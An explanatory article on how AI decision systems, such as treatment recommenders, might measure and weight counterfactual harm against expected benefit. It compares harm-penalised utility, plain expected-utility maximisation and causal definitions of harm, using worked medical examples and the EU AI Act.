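# Expected harm and benefit in AI decision objectives: how harm is measured, weighted and added up

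## Background: when two treatments save equally many but harm differently

Expected harm is a forecast of how much worse off an action will leave people than they would otherwise have been, averaged over the possible outcomes. Systems that make choices on people's behalf, such as software that recommends medical treatments, are usually designed to achieve the best average outcome. Critics think this goal ignores whether the action caused a bad outcome or the outcome would have happened anyway, a distinction that matters to doctors and courts and in many moral codes. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the objective should include harm in this sense, how to measure it, and how much it should count against benefit.

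Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments save the same number of people, because 80 of every 100 patients survive on either one. On treatment 1, the survivors are the 60 patients it cures and half of the remaining 40, who survive the disease unaided.

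Richens and colleagues write that doctors still systematically favour treatment 1, because it kills nobody. They offer this as an observation about medical practice, not as a survey result. The preference fits the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which puts a doctor's duty not to injure patients above the duty to help them, since only treatment 2 injures anyone.

### Expected utility

Decision theory compares uncertain actions by giving each outcome a number, its utility, for how good that outcome is for the person concerned. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

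E[U | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) · U(a, x, y)

Here a is the action, x is what the doctor knows about the patient beforehand, and y is the outcome. The utilities represent the patient's preferences, which may differ from the decision system's objective. Suppose the patient cares only about survival, so that living scores 1 and dying scores 0. Expected utility is then the chance of survival, which is 0.5 with no treatment and 0.8 with either treatment. A system that maximises expected utility will always treat, but it could choose either drug.

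Making the system cautious about risk does not break the tie. A common method is to subtract a penalty for variance, the spread of the outcomes around their average. Both drugs give an 80% chance of survival, so both have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and receive the same penalty.

### Patient types, potential outcomes and causal models

The two treatments differ only in what would have happened to the same patient under a different choice. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, where Y_a is the outcome a person would have if the doctor took action a. Every patient in the example has three potential outcomes: Y_0 with no treatment, Y_1 under treatment 1 and Y_2 under treatment 2. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, trace the framework to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. They also restate its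 central difficulty, which is that the doctor sees only one of each patient's potential outcomes. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

A structural causal model fills in the missing ones by assumption. It consists of

- the variables that people can observe, here the treatment and whether the patient lives;
- background factors that they cannot observe, with a probability for each;
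- a diagram of arrows, without loops, for which variables directly affect which;
- an equation for each observable variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its background factor.

Only the background factors in such a model are random. Once they have values, the equations determine everything else. To model a doctor's intervention, one replaces the equation for the treatment with a chosen value. To find what would have happened under another treatment, one keeps the patient's background factors the same and runs the equations again with that treatment.

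Richens and colleagues model patients using three factors. Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. An untreated patient lives if robust. A patient on treatment 1 lives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 lives if not allergic. The model assumes that the three factors are independent, so a robust patient is as likely as any other to be resistant or allergic. We can therefore multiply the probabilities to find, for example, that the share of patients who are both robust and allergic is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Doing the same for every combination gives six types of patient.

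| Patients per 100 | Background factors | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | robust, not allergic | lives | lives | lives |
| 10 | robust, allergic | lives | lives | dies |
| 24 | not robust, not resistant, not allergic | dies | lives | lives |
| 6 | not robust, not resistant, allergic | dies | lives | dies |
| 16 | not robust, resistant, not allergic | dies | dies | lives |
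| 4 | not robust, resistant, allergic | dies | dies | dies |
| **Survivors** | | **50** | **80** | **80** |

Twenty patients in a hundred die under either treatment. Everyone who dies on treatment 1 would also have died untreated, but ten of the twenty who die on treatment 2, those who are both robust and allergic, would have lived without it.

The six rows make up the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which describes how a person's outcomes under different actions are related. A randomised trial with three groups would reveal the bottom line of the table but not the rows above it, which depend on the independence assumption. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would still save 80 in 100, but the row of robust, allergic patients would be empty.

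Some statisticians doubt that the rows describe anything real. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that it makes sense to speak of a patient's definite response to a drug he never took only if the present state of the world fully determines its future. Even then, they say, a doctor who lacks the information to predict that response cannot use it. The causal model above is deterministic in this way, since a patient's three background factors determine his outcome under every treatment before the doctor chooses one.

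### Factual and counterfactual objectives

An objective is the score that a decision system is built to maximize. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the average of some function J(a, x, y) of the action a, the circumstances x and the outcome y that occurs. Anyone with enough records of all three can estimate this average. Expected utility is a factual objective, and so are most cost functions and the rewards that engineers use to train software by trial and error.

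A counterfactual objective also depends on what would have happened under another action. Koch and colleagues write the score for a choice between two actions as a function of the action and both potential outcomes, only one of which will occur. Such a score can reflect the doctor's maxim, for instance by counting a survival as 1, a death that the disease would have caused anyway as 0, and the death of a patient who would have lived untreated as −1. This scoring ranks treatment 1 above treatment 2, and survival rates alone are not enough to compute the score.

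The most common yardstick in medical statistics, the average treatment effect, looks as if it should fall on the counterfactual side. It is the average, over all patients, of the difference between the outcome with treatment and the outcome without:

E[Y_a − Y_0] = E[Y_a] − E[Y_0]

The left-hand side refers to two outcomes of the same person. But the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, and each average on the right-hand side needs only one group of patients. Researchers can therefore measure the effect by treating one group, leaving a similar group untreated, and subtracting the untreated group's survival rate from the treated group's. In the example, this gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both drugs. The result doesn't show how the drugs differ, because a net gain of 30 lives among 100 patients may mean 30 saved and none lost, or 40 saved and ten lost.

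Dawid and Senn describe the standard rule for treating a single patient in terms of the treatment effect. This effect is +1 if the patient would recover with the drug but die without it, −1 if the patient would die with it but recover without it, and 0 if the drug would not change the outcome. The doctor cannot know which of these holds, but can estimate the average effect among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and should treat when that average is above zero. When there are several drugs, choosing the one with the largest average effect is equivalent to maximising expected utility in this example, because each drug's effect is measured against the same untreated survival rate.

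A factual objective can take the choice of drug into account, because the action is one of the inputs to the function J. A designer could make every death after treatment 2 count for more than a death after treatment 1, and treatment 1 would then score better here. But this would penalise all 20 deaths on treatment 2 equally, including those of the ten patients whom the disease would have killed anyway.

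### The comparative account of harm

The idea that harm depends on what would otherwise have happened comes from philosophy, where it is usually called the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Treatment 2 therefore harms the patients who are robust and allergic, and treatment 1 harms nobody.

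Richens and colleagues adopt this account, except that they measure harm against a default action, which need not be doing nothing. For a new medicine, the natural default may be a placebo, and for a negligence claim it may be what a competent doctor would normally do.

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on which alternative outcome it is compared with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a system that looks for tumours in brain scans and is more accurate overall than human readers. It misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family can say that the hospital harmed him, because a human reader would probably have saved him. The hospital can accept that a human reader would probably have saved him, but answer that using the system was the best policy and that his death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy.

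The comparative account also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases, whichever default is used. In one that Beckers and colleagues discuss, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, so on this account the bombing did not harm them, yet most people would say that it did. Omissions raise a different problem, because it is often unclear whether someone who fails to act, such as a neighbour who promised to water the plants and did not, has caused harm or merely withheld a benefit.

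Difficulties like these led the philosopher Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, to call harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommend replacing it with better-behaved notions. Neither group of computer scientists accepts that advice. Both point out that the hard cases closely resemble well-known puzzles about what it means for one event to cause another, and both expect formal causal models to help. Richens and colleagues keep the comparison with a default action, while Beckers and colleagues use a more elaborate definition of causation and add a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm.

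### Why designers of AI systems want a number

A doctor can act on an informal sense of what harming a patient means. Automated systems have no such sense, as Beckers and colleagues note, so their designers have to supply a formal definition. If a system must also weigh harm against benefit, the definition has to quantify harm.

European law takes a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Under Recital 52, in the Council of the European Union's published text, the decision about which stand-alone systems are high-risk should take into account "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". Under *Article 9*, in the Commission's edition,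 providers of high-risk systems must estimate the risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

All of this resembles a calculation of expected harm, but the Act does not define harm. Beckers and colleagues cite a Commission document from the drafting stage that records stakeholders' requests for a definition. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 as adopted is of harm, and the amendments of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not add one. A company that builds a treatment recommender therefore has to decide for itself whether a death that the drug failed to prevent counts the same as a death that the drug caused. It has some time to decide, because the high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and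 from 2 August 2028 for products under sectoral legislation, including medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Some researchers already build a numerical limit on harm into their designs. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps a human expert classify cases by narrowing down the possible answers. Harm here means that an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of the software. The user sets a limit between 0 and 1, and the method searches for software settings that keep the average harm below it.

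### Three positions

Richens and colleagues propose that a decision system subtract expected harm from expected utility, with harm measured relative to a default action and multiplied by a chosen weight. Dawid and Senn argue that the system should maximise only expected utility, because any other rule using the same information about patients leads to fewer recoveries. Beckers and colleagues would measure how far an action causes a person to fall short of a default utility, taking every available alternative into account. Under their approach, even treatment 1 can count as harmful to the 16 patients in a hundred whom only treatment 2 would have saved.

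## Giving expected harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues define how much harm an action has done once its outcome is observed. Their objective penalises expected harm, which is the average of that quantity over the possible outcomes.

### Harm and benefit after the outcome

Suppose a patient with characteristics x received action a and had outcome y, and let ā be the default action. The harm that the action did is

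h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

and the benefit is

b(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*)}

Here y* is an outcome that the patient might have had under the default. Each term compares the patient's actual utility with the utility of one such outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. The probability is conditional on how the treatment turned out, because the actual result is evidence about the patient's background factors.

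In the two-treatment example, with no treatment as the default, a patient who dies on treatment 2 must have been allergic to it. Of the 20 allergic patients in every hundred, ten are robust and would have lived untreated, so the harm of such a death is 0.5. This is an average of two cases that the doctor cannot tell apart, one in which the drug took the patient's life and one in which he would have died anyway. Nobody who dies on treatment 1 would have lived untreated, so the harm of a death on that treatment is 0.

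Taking the max with zero stops gains from cancelling losses. Suppose a patient lives five years after an operation, and without it would have lived either two years or nine, with equal probability. If utility is years of life, the expected harm is ½ × 4 = 2 and the expected benefit is ½ × 3 = 1.5. Without the max, the two cases would average to −0.5, which looks like a slight setback, although the patient either gained three years or lost four. Gains and losses also cancel across patients, which is why the average treatment effect is 0.3 for both drugs.

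### Expected harm before the action

A doctor choosing a treatment does not yet know y, so she averages over the outcomes that the treatment might produce:

E[h | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) · h(a, x, y)

Expected benefit is calculated in the same way as expected harm. A patient on treatment 2 has a 20% chance of dying, with a harm of 0.5, and an 80% chance of surviving, with no harm, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Half of the survivors would have died untreated, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Of every 100 patients who receive it, 80 survive, including 30 who would have died untreated, so its expected benefit is 0.3.

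When survival scores 1 and death scores 0, these figures are shares of patients. Expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after the action but would have lived under the default, P(Y_ā = 1, Y_a = 0).

The default action always has zero expected harm, because harm is measured by comparison with the default. Half of untreated patients die, but none of those deaths counts as a harm. Richens and colleagues stress that this does not make the default morally good or safe. It is a baseline, like the control group in a trial, and a different baseline would give different harm figures.

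### Expected gain equals benefit minus harm

Theorem 1 in *Counterfactual harm* connects these quantities to ordinary expected utility:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

The proof starts from the fact that max{0, u} − max{0, −u} = u for any number u. Let u be the difference U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*). For each pair of outcomes, benefit minus harm is then just this difference, and averaging over all pairs gives

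E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = Σ_y,y* P(Y_a = y, Y_ā = y* | x) · [U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*)]

The first utility in the brackets depends only on y and the second only on y*. The sum therefore splits into two averages, E[U | a, x] and E[U | ā, x], which proves the theorem if no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

The final expression does not depend on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, and neither does the average treatment effect, so a trial can measure benefit minus harm but not either one separately. In the example, this difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2).

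A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in expected harm that comes with an equal increase in expected benefit. Treatment 2 has 0.1 more expected benefit than treatment 1 and 0.1 more expected harm, so the two have the same expected utility. An imaginary treatment 3 could cure all 50 patients who would otherwise die and kill 20 of the 50 who would otherwise live. It too would leave 80 survivors in a hundred, so its expected utility would equal that of the other two.

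### The harm penalty

To make a system prefer the less harmful of two such actions, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

They call λ the harm aversion, by analogy with the risk aversion of economics. Taking expectations and applying Theorem 1 gives

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) · E[h | a, x]

The first term is the same for every action, so the ranking depends only on benefit minus (1 + λ) times harm. The system will cause one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. Equivalently, it will give up as much as λ units of expected utility to avoid one unit of expected harm.

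At λ = 0, the system is harm-indifferent and maximises ordinary expected utility. A positive λ makes it harm-averse. Richens and colleagues call a system with a negative λ harm-seeking, because it will accept lower expected utility for the sake of more harm. At λ = −1, for example, harm drops out of the formula and only benefit counts, so the system would choose the imaginary treatment 3. Below −1, the system would count harm as a gain.

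For the two treatments, expected harm-penalised utility works out as follows:

| λ | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With any positive λ, treatment 1 scores higher than treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that an agent maximising harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never chooses an action when an alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They also argue that no objective based only on outcomes can guarantee this in every environment.

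The size of λ matters when the less harmful treatment is unavailable. If the only choice is between treatment 2 and no treatment, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 wins only if λ is below 3. Treatment 2 saves four patients for each one it kills, which is exactly the ratio needed to tie with no treatment when λ = 3. In general, an action with some expected harm beats the default only if the ratio of its expected benefit to its expected harm exceeds 1 + λ.

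With λ above 3, the system would leave everyone untreated. Of every 100 patients, 50 would then survive instead of 80, so a patient who cares only about surviving would want the drug. Withholding it would spare the 10 patients it would have killed, but the 40 it would have saved would die.

### Repeated decisions and indirect harm

Many treatments involve a series of choices, and engineers sometimes use reinforcement learning for these, which means training software by rewarding good results. Such software estimates a value Q for each action a in each state s of the patient, adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting a harm penalty at every step:

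Q(a, s) = Σ_s' P(s' | a, s) · [R(a, s, s') − λ · h(a, s, s') + γ · Σ_a' π(a' | s') · Q(a', s')]

In this formula, s' is the patient's next state, R is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and π is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. Harm at each step is how far the reward falls short of what the standard treatment would have brought this patient from the same state. The formula is proposed for illnesses such as major depression, where guidelines supply a standard treatment as the default. Under this formula, a therapy that makes a patient worse this month and much better next month incurs a harm penalty for the first month, even though the later gain counts in full as reward.

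In another extension, Richens and colleagues also define harm along chosen causal paths, to deal with damage that somebody else would have done anyway. In one of their examples, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone, so there is no harm under the basic definition. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, they compare it with a case in which Alice takes nothing and Eve, as in reality, does not rob Bob. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's direct harm is their full value. By the same method, the drone attack on the refugee camp would be a harm, because the rebels did not in fact attack.

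Someone still has to choose which causal paths count when measuring harm. Suppose that Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In a second story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same causal equations, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft. By the direct harm measure she harmed him in both stories, and by the total harm measure she harmed him in neither. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous until the person asking decides whether to include the effect on Eve. That is a reasonable answer for a philosopher analysing a single case, but the designer of an automated system has to decide in advance for every case the system might meet.

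### A worked example with a real drug

Richens and colleagues show how λ affects a practical decision by applying their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take the relation between dose and effect from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pooled five randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective symptoms. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which rates 30 items from 1 to 7. In the pooled results, the average improvement over placebo rises from 4.5 points at 5 mg a day to 8.1 at 10 mg and 10.0 at 15 mg. It peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and then declines slightly.

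Richens and colleagues model a patient's improvement y at dose a as

y = θ₁ · a + θ₂ · f(a) + ε

where f(a) is a smooth function that bends the line so that the effect levels off. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random around 0.937 and −1.156, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and ε is noise. The default is a dose of zero, and utility is the improvement in symptoms. A patient therefore suffers harm when the random coefficients make him worse on the drug than he would have been without it.

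Let Δ be the average improvement over a zero dose and σ the spread of that improvement, so that σ² = 0.03a² + 0.10f(a)². Expected harm then has an exact formula:

E[h | a] = σ · φ(Δ/σ) − Δ · Φ(−Δ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. Harm increases with the spread and decreases with the average improvement.

Richens and colleagues compute the best dose for λ = 0, 10 and 100. With no harm penalty (λ = 0), the best dose is 19.3 mg a day, the peak of the average curve. At λ = 100, it falls to 17.3 mg. Their plot of harm against effect shows that lowering the dose somewhat from the peak can cut expected harm by 50% while losing 0.2% of the effect, or by 90% while losing 2%.

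The trade looks favourable because the average curve is almost flat near its peak. Between 17.3 and 19.3 mg, the average improvement grows by less than 0.1 points, while the spread σ grows from about 3.4 to 4.0. The last two milligrams therefore add little benefit and a relatively large amount of harm. For the same reason, any positive λ would lower the dose at least slightly.

The amounts behind these percentages are small. With the published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. Roughly four simulated patients in a thousand do worse than they would have on a zero dose. Cutting this harm by 90% requires a dose of about 16.3 mg, which is lower than the dose chosen at λ = 100, and gives up 0.2 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of average harm. At 17.3 mg, harm falls by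 about 78% and the effect by 0.9%.

### What the dose figures depend on

The study's results come from a model, and nobody has tested whether fewer patients get worse on the lower dose. The harm figures also depend on Richens and colleagues' assumption that the noise ε is the same for each patient with and without the drug. The noise therefore cancels when the two outcomes are compared, and harm comes only from the variation in θ₁ and θ₂.

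Other assumptions fit the same trial averages but give very different answers. If the drug improved every patient's score by the same amount, it would harm nobody. This is plausible, because in one of the five trials the scores had a standard deviation of 18.3 points in all four groups, as expected if the drug shifted everyone's score equally. Suppose instead that a patient's scores with and without the drug were unrelated, and that each had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 points, a typical value in the other trials. Expected harm at the peak dose would then be about 9.5 points, nearly two thousand times the figure in the study.

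Richens and colleagues treat the variances of 0.03 and 0.10 as differences between patients, but Crippa and Orsini report them as the statistical uncertainty in the pooled average curve and use them to draw confidence intervals around it. More trials would reduce this uncertainty without making the patients more alike. On this reading, the 0.005 points mostly reflect doubt about whether the drug works on average, and are almost no help in estimating how many patients it makes worse.

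Crippa and Orsini also report a covariance of −0.05 between the two coefficients, meaning that errors in one tend to offset errors in the other. Richens and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the coefficients are independent. Including the covariance reduces the spread so much that expected harm at the peak dose falls below a billionth of a point, and even λ = 100 would leave the recommended dose at 19.3 mg. The example therefore shows how the method works, but it is not evidence that patients on 19.3 mg are suffering avoidable harm.

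Later research gives better reasons for a lower dose, and they don't depend on a harm penalty. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies of aripiprazole with 3,228 adult participants. It found that the effect levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, with 95% of the maximum at 10.2 mg, although other versions of the model put the plateau as high as 20 mg. It also notes that side effects of antipsychotics, such as weight gain and movement disorders, increase with dose. The utility in the earlier example counts only symptoms. If it also counted side effects, a system could recommend less than 19.3 mg by maximising ordinary expected utility.

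### Choosing λ

Richens and colleagues do not give a procedure for choosing λ. They say only that a fairly large value suits medicine, where an intervention needs a high ratio of expected benefit to harm, and they cite a US Food and Drug Administration plan for assessing benefits and risks. One could infer λ from decisions that people already accept. A hospital that requires a drug to save at least four patients for each one it kills has a λ of 3, and one that requires at least 101 has a λ of 100. The units of utility do not affect λ, because it depends only on a ratio.

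A value of λ that seems sensible for one decision can be drastic for another. In the aripiprazole model, λ = 100 reduces the drug's effect by less than 1%. For a hospital that has only treatment 2, the same λ would mean withholding it, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die. A designer who picks λ from dose curves could not safely reuse it to choose between treatment and no treatment.

The formula also doesn't specify whose attitude λ should express. Richens and colleagues define U as the preferences of the person affected but describe λ as the harm aversion of the agent, meaning the doctor or the system. Elsewhere they suggest that an investor may mind losses caused by her assistant more than losses caused by the market. In that case, the extra weight would be part of her own preferences.

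These two readings lead to different practices. If λ expresses the patient's own preference, the doctor should ask for it, and use λ = 0 for a patient who does not care how he might die. If it expresses a doctor's duty not to injure, a hospital or regulator could set a single value for everyone, which would sometimes override what a well-informed patient wants. Letting patients set λ is easier to justify when they can choose and bear all the consequences themselves. A common value is easier to justify when patients are unconscious, or when an institution is accountable for its policy as a whole.

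Furukawa and colleagues recommend including patients' perspectives when weighing the risks and benefits of antipsychotic doses, and choosing the dose jointly with the patient. Their concern is side effects, which belong in U. A designer has to keep U separate from λ, the extra weight on harm. If U already gives a lower score to deaths caused by the drug, adding λ would count those deaths twice.

A single λ may also be too crude. Richens and colleagues mention that each causal path could have its own λ, so that a system could be very reluctant to injure someone directly and less reluctant to act when any harm would result from other people's choices. This matches a common moral distinction, but somebody would have to choose and defend a value of λ for each path.

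A designer can also set a limit on harm instead of giving it extra weight, as in the decision-support method described earlier. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for deciding whom to treat, in which the user sets a maximum probability α that a patient ends up worse off than without treatment. The method tries to identify the patients whom treatment might harm and to avoid treating them. Treating a randomly chosen share α of patients would also satisfy the limit, since untreated patients cannot be harmed by this measure, but it would forgo most of the benefit. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) also limits harm, and allows for several treatments and for an existing policy as the baseline.

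A limit on expected harm is closely related to a weight on it. Suppose that treatment 2 is the only drug and that doctors cannot tell who is allergic. With a limit of 5% on expected harm, they could treat half the patients, chosen at random, and 65 in a hundred would survive. Each further unit of harm allowed would add three units of expected utility, so the limit implies a weight of λ = 3. A hospital that used λ directly would treat everyone if λ were below 3 and nobody if it were above 3. The limit is easier to explain to the public, but it gives no reason to reduce harm further once the policy complies.

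Whoever sets a limit must also decide whether to count the people harmed or add up what they lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the share of people harmed the harm rate and the expected loss the harm value. The two are equal when the only outcomes are life and death, but they differ when injuries vary in severity. Ten people who each lose one unit of utility have the same total loss as one person who loses ten, but ten times the harm rate. The penalty that Richens and colleagues propose depends on the total loss, so it treats these two cases alike for any λ.

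## Maximising expected utility with no extra weight on harm

A designer who sets λ to zero has no weight or limit to choose. This is the usual option in statistical decision theory. Dawid and Senn defend it against proposals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others to base treatment decisions on patients' unobserved potential outcomes. They call these proposals "dangerously misguided" and advise against using them in practice. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make many of the same arguments but say they are not promoting either approach.

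### Deciding by what a trial can measure

A doctor's choice of treatment can affect whether her patient lives, but not whether he would have lived without that treatment. To choose well, she needs to know how likely each outcome is under each treatment for patients like him, and how good each outcome would be. A randomised trial can supply the probabilities. On this view, the six patient types in the two-treatment example don't help a doctor who cannot tell them apart, because she has to give them all the same treatment.

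Sarvet and Stensrud add that there is no direct evidence that such types exist. Even if they do, patients almost never learn which type they belong to. A hospital can count the survivors under its policy but not how many of the dead would have lived untreated, so nobody can check whether a harm-averse policy has achieved its aim. The objection is weaker when the cause of death can be identified. A post-mortem might show that a patient died of an allergic reaction to treatment 2, but not whether that patient would have survived the disease untreated.

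They also argue that a harm-averse policy leads to more deaths. When the outcome is survival, giving extra weight to harm amounts to minimising deaths subject to additional constraints. A policy that minimises deaths without those constraints cannot lead to more deaths, so under the harm-averse policy, "in general, more people will die". This follows from the definitions alone. When the two policies choose different treatments, the harm-averse policy saves fewer people unless both treatments save equally many. Supporters of the extra weight can accept this because they think that deaths caused by a treatment matter more than deaths it fails to prevent.

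### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud use the name counterfactual harm for what Richens and colleagues measure. They contrast it with interventionist harm, a fall in average utility caused by a treatment. In symbols, treatment a causes interventionist harm to patients with characteristics x if

E[U | a, x] < E[U | ā, x]

where ā is no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, extend the definition to several treatments by taking ā to be the current standard of care. A trial with one group on each treatment can measure both sides of the inequality.

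Neither drug in the two-treatment example causes interventionist harm, because both give an 80% chance of survival, compared with 50% for untreated patients. If treatment 1 is the standard of care, leaving patients untreated is harmful because it lowers their chance of survival from 80% to 50%. When no treatment is the default, Richens and colleagues' measure instead assigns it zero harm, as it does any default.

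Whether a treatment causes interventionist harm depends on what the doctor knows. Sarvet and Stensrud define a patient's relevant characteristics as the most detailed set of recorded facts for which the doctor knows which option is better on average. If a new test could identify the 20 patients in a hundred who are allergic to treatment 2, giving them that treatment would become an interventionist harm, because they would all die on it, while half of them would live without treatment. The doctor could instead give treatment 2 to the other 80, who would all survive, and treatment 1 to the allergic patients, 16 of whom would survive. The test would raise the number of survivors from 80 to 96 even if the doctor gave no extra weight to harm. Defenders of expected utility can therefore say that the way to prevent deaths from treatment 2 is to find out who is allergic.

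Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether "first, do no harm" refers to counterfactual harm. They draw on *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which links a standard of due care to the duty not to impose risks of harm. Doctors routinely accept a new drug as no worse than an old one because a trial found similar average outcomes. Some patients may do worse on the new drug than they would have on the old one, but a doctor who prescribes it still meets the standard. This is good evidence of how the profession judges doctors, but it does not show that the profession is right to ignore that some patients may do worse.

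Sarvet and Stensrud make a similar argument about American malpractice law, under which a court must decide whether the patient would have escaped injury "but for" the doctor's action. They read the case law as requiring certainty, even though the test sounds counterfactual. We can be certain that a drug killed a patient who would otherwise have lived only if patients like him always die with the drug and always live without it, and a trial can establish both facts. The argument depends on their reading of the law. If a court needs only to find that the drug more probably than not made the difference, survival rates often won't be enough to decide the case.

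### Why equal weights need only a trial

When patients either live or die, they fall into four groups: those a drug would save (a share B of all patients), those it would kill (H), those who would live either way (L) and those who would die either way (D). By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the average treatment effect is B − H, so treating when benefit is more probable than harm is the same as treating when the average effect is positive. A doctor can therefore follow this rule using the average effect alone, without knowing B or H.

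With any extra weight on harm, trial data no longer determine the drug's score. Moving one patient out of H and one out of B, and putting one into L and one into D, leaves both survival rates the same, so no trial could detect the change. With equal weights the score also stays the same, because the change removes one harm and one benefit. With a harm penalty, the harm counted as 1 + λ and the benefit as 1, so removing both raises the score by λ. Sarvet and Stensrud give the general condition, known as gain equality: the gains from treating one patient in B and one in H must equal, in total, the gains from treating one in L and one in D. An objective that meets this condition can be calculated from trial data alone, even if it refers to counterfactual outcomes.

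### Mueller and Pearl's two groups

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that average effects hide facts that patients would want to know. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain. If it doesn't affect survival, everybody should want it. If it both saves and kills, people in mild pain may refuse it, while others may welcome a chance of a cure.

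Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from a trial, but Mueller and Pearl show that they sometimes can from records of patients who made their own choices. If everyone survives when free to take or avoid the drug, the choice must matter, so the drug cannot be both harmless and useless. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it lived, the drug cannot cure anyone, because the patients who took it were not cured and the rest did not need a cure.

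Their main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, it raises survival by about 28 percentage points for both women and men. After approval, a survey records who chooses to take it and who survives.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug in the survey | 70% | 70% |
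| Survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| **Probability of benefit** | **27.9%** | **49%** |
| **Probability of harm** | **0%** | **21%** |

The trial alone shows only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 21% in each group. It cannot be higher because the drug can kill only people who would have survived without it, and they make up 21% of each group.

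Among men, the survey raises the lower limit on the probability of harm to 21%. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but when all men take the drug, only 49% do. Treatment changes only for the men who would have avoided the drug, so the extra deaths must occur among them. At least 21% of men would therefore live without the drug and die with it. The trial already rules out a higher figure, so the probability of harm is exactly 21%.

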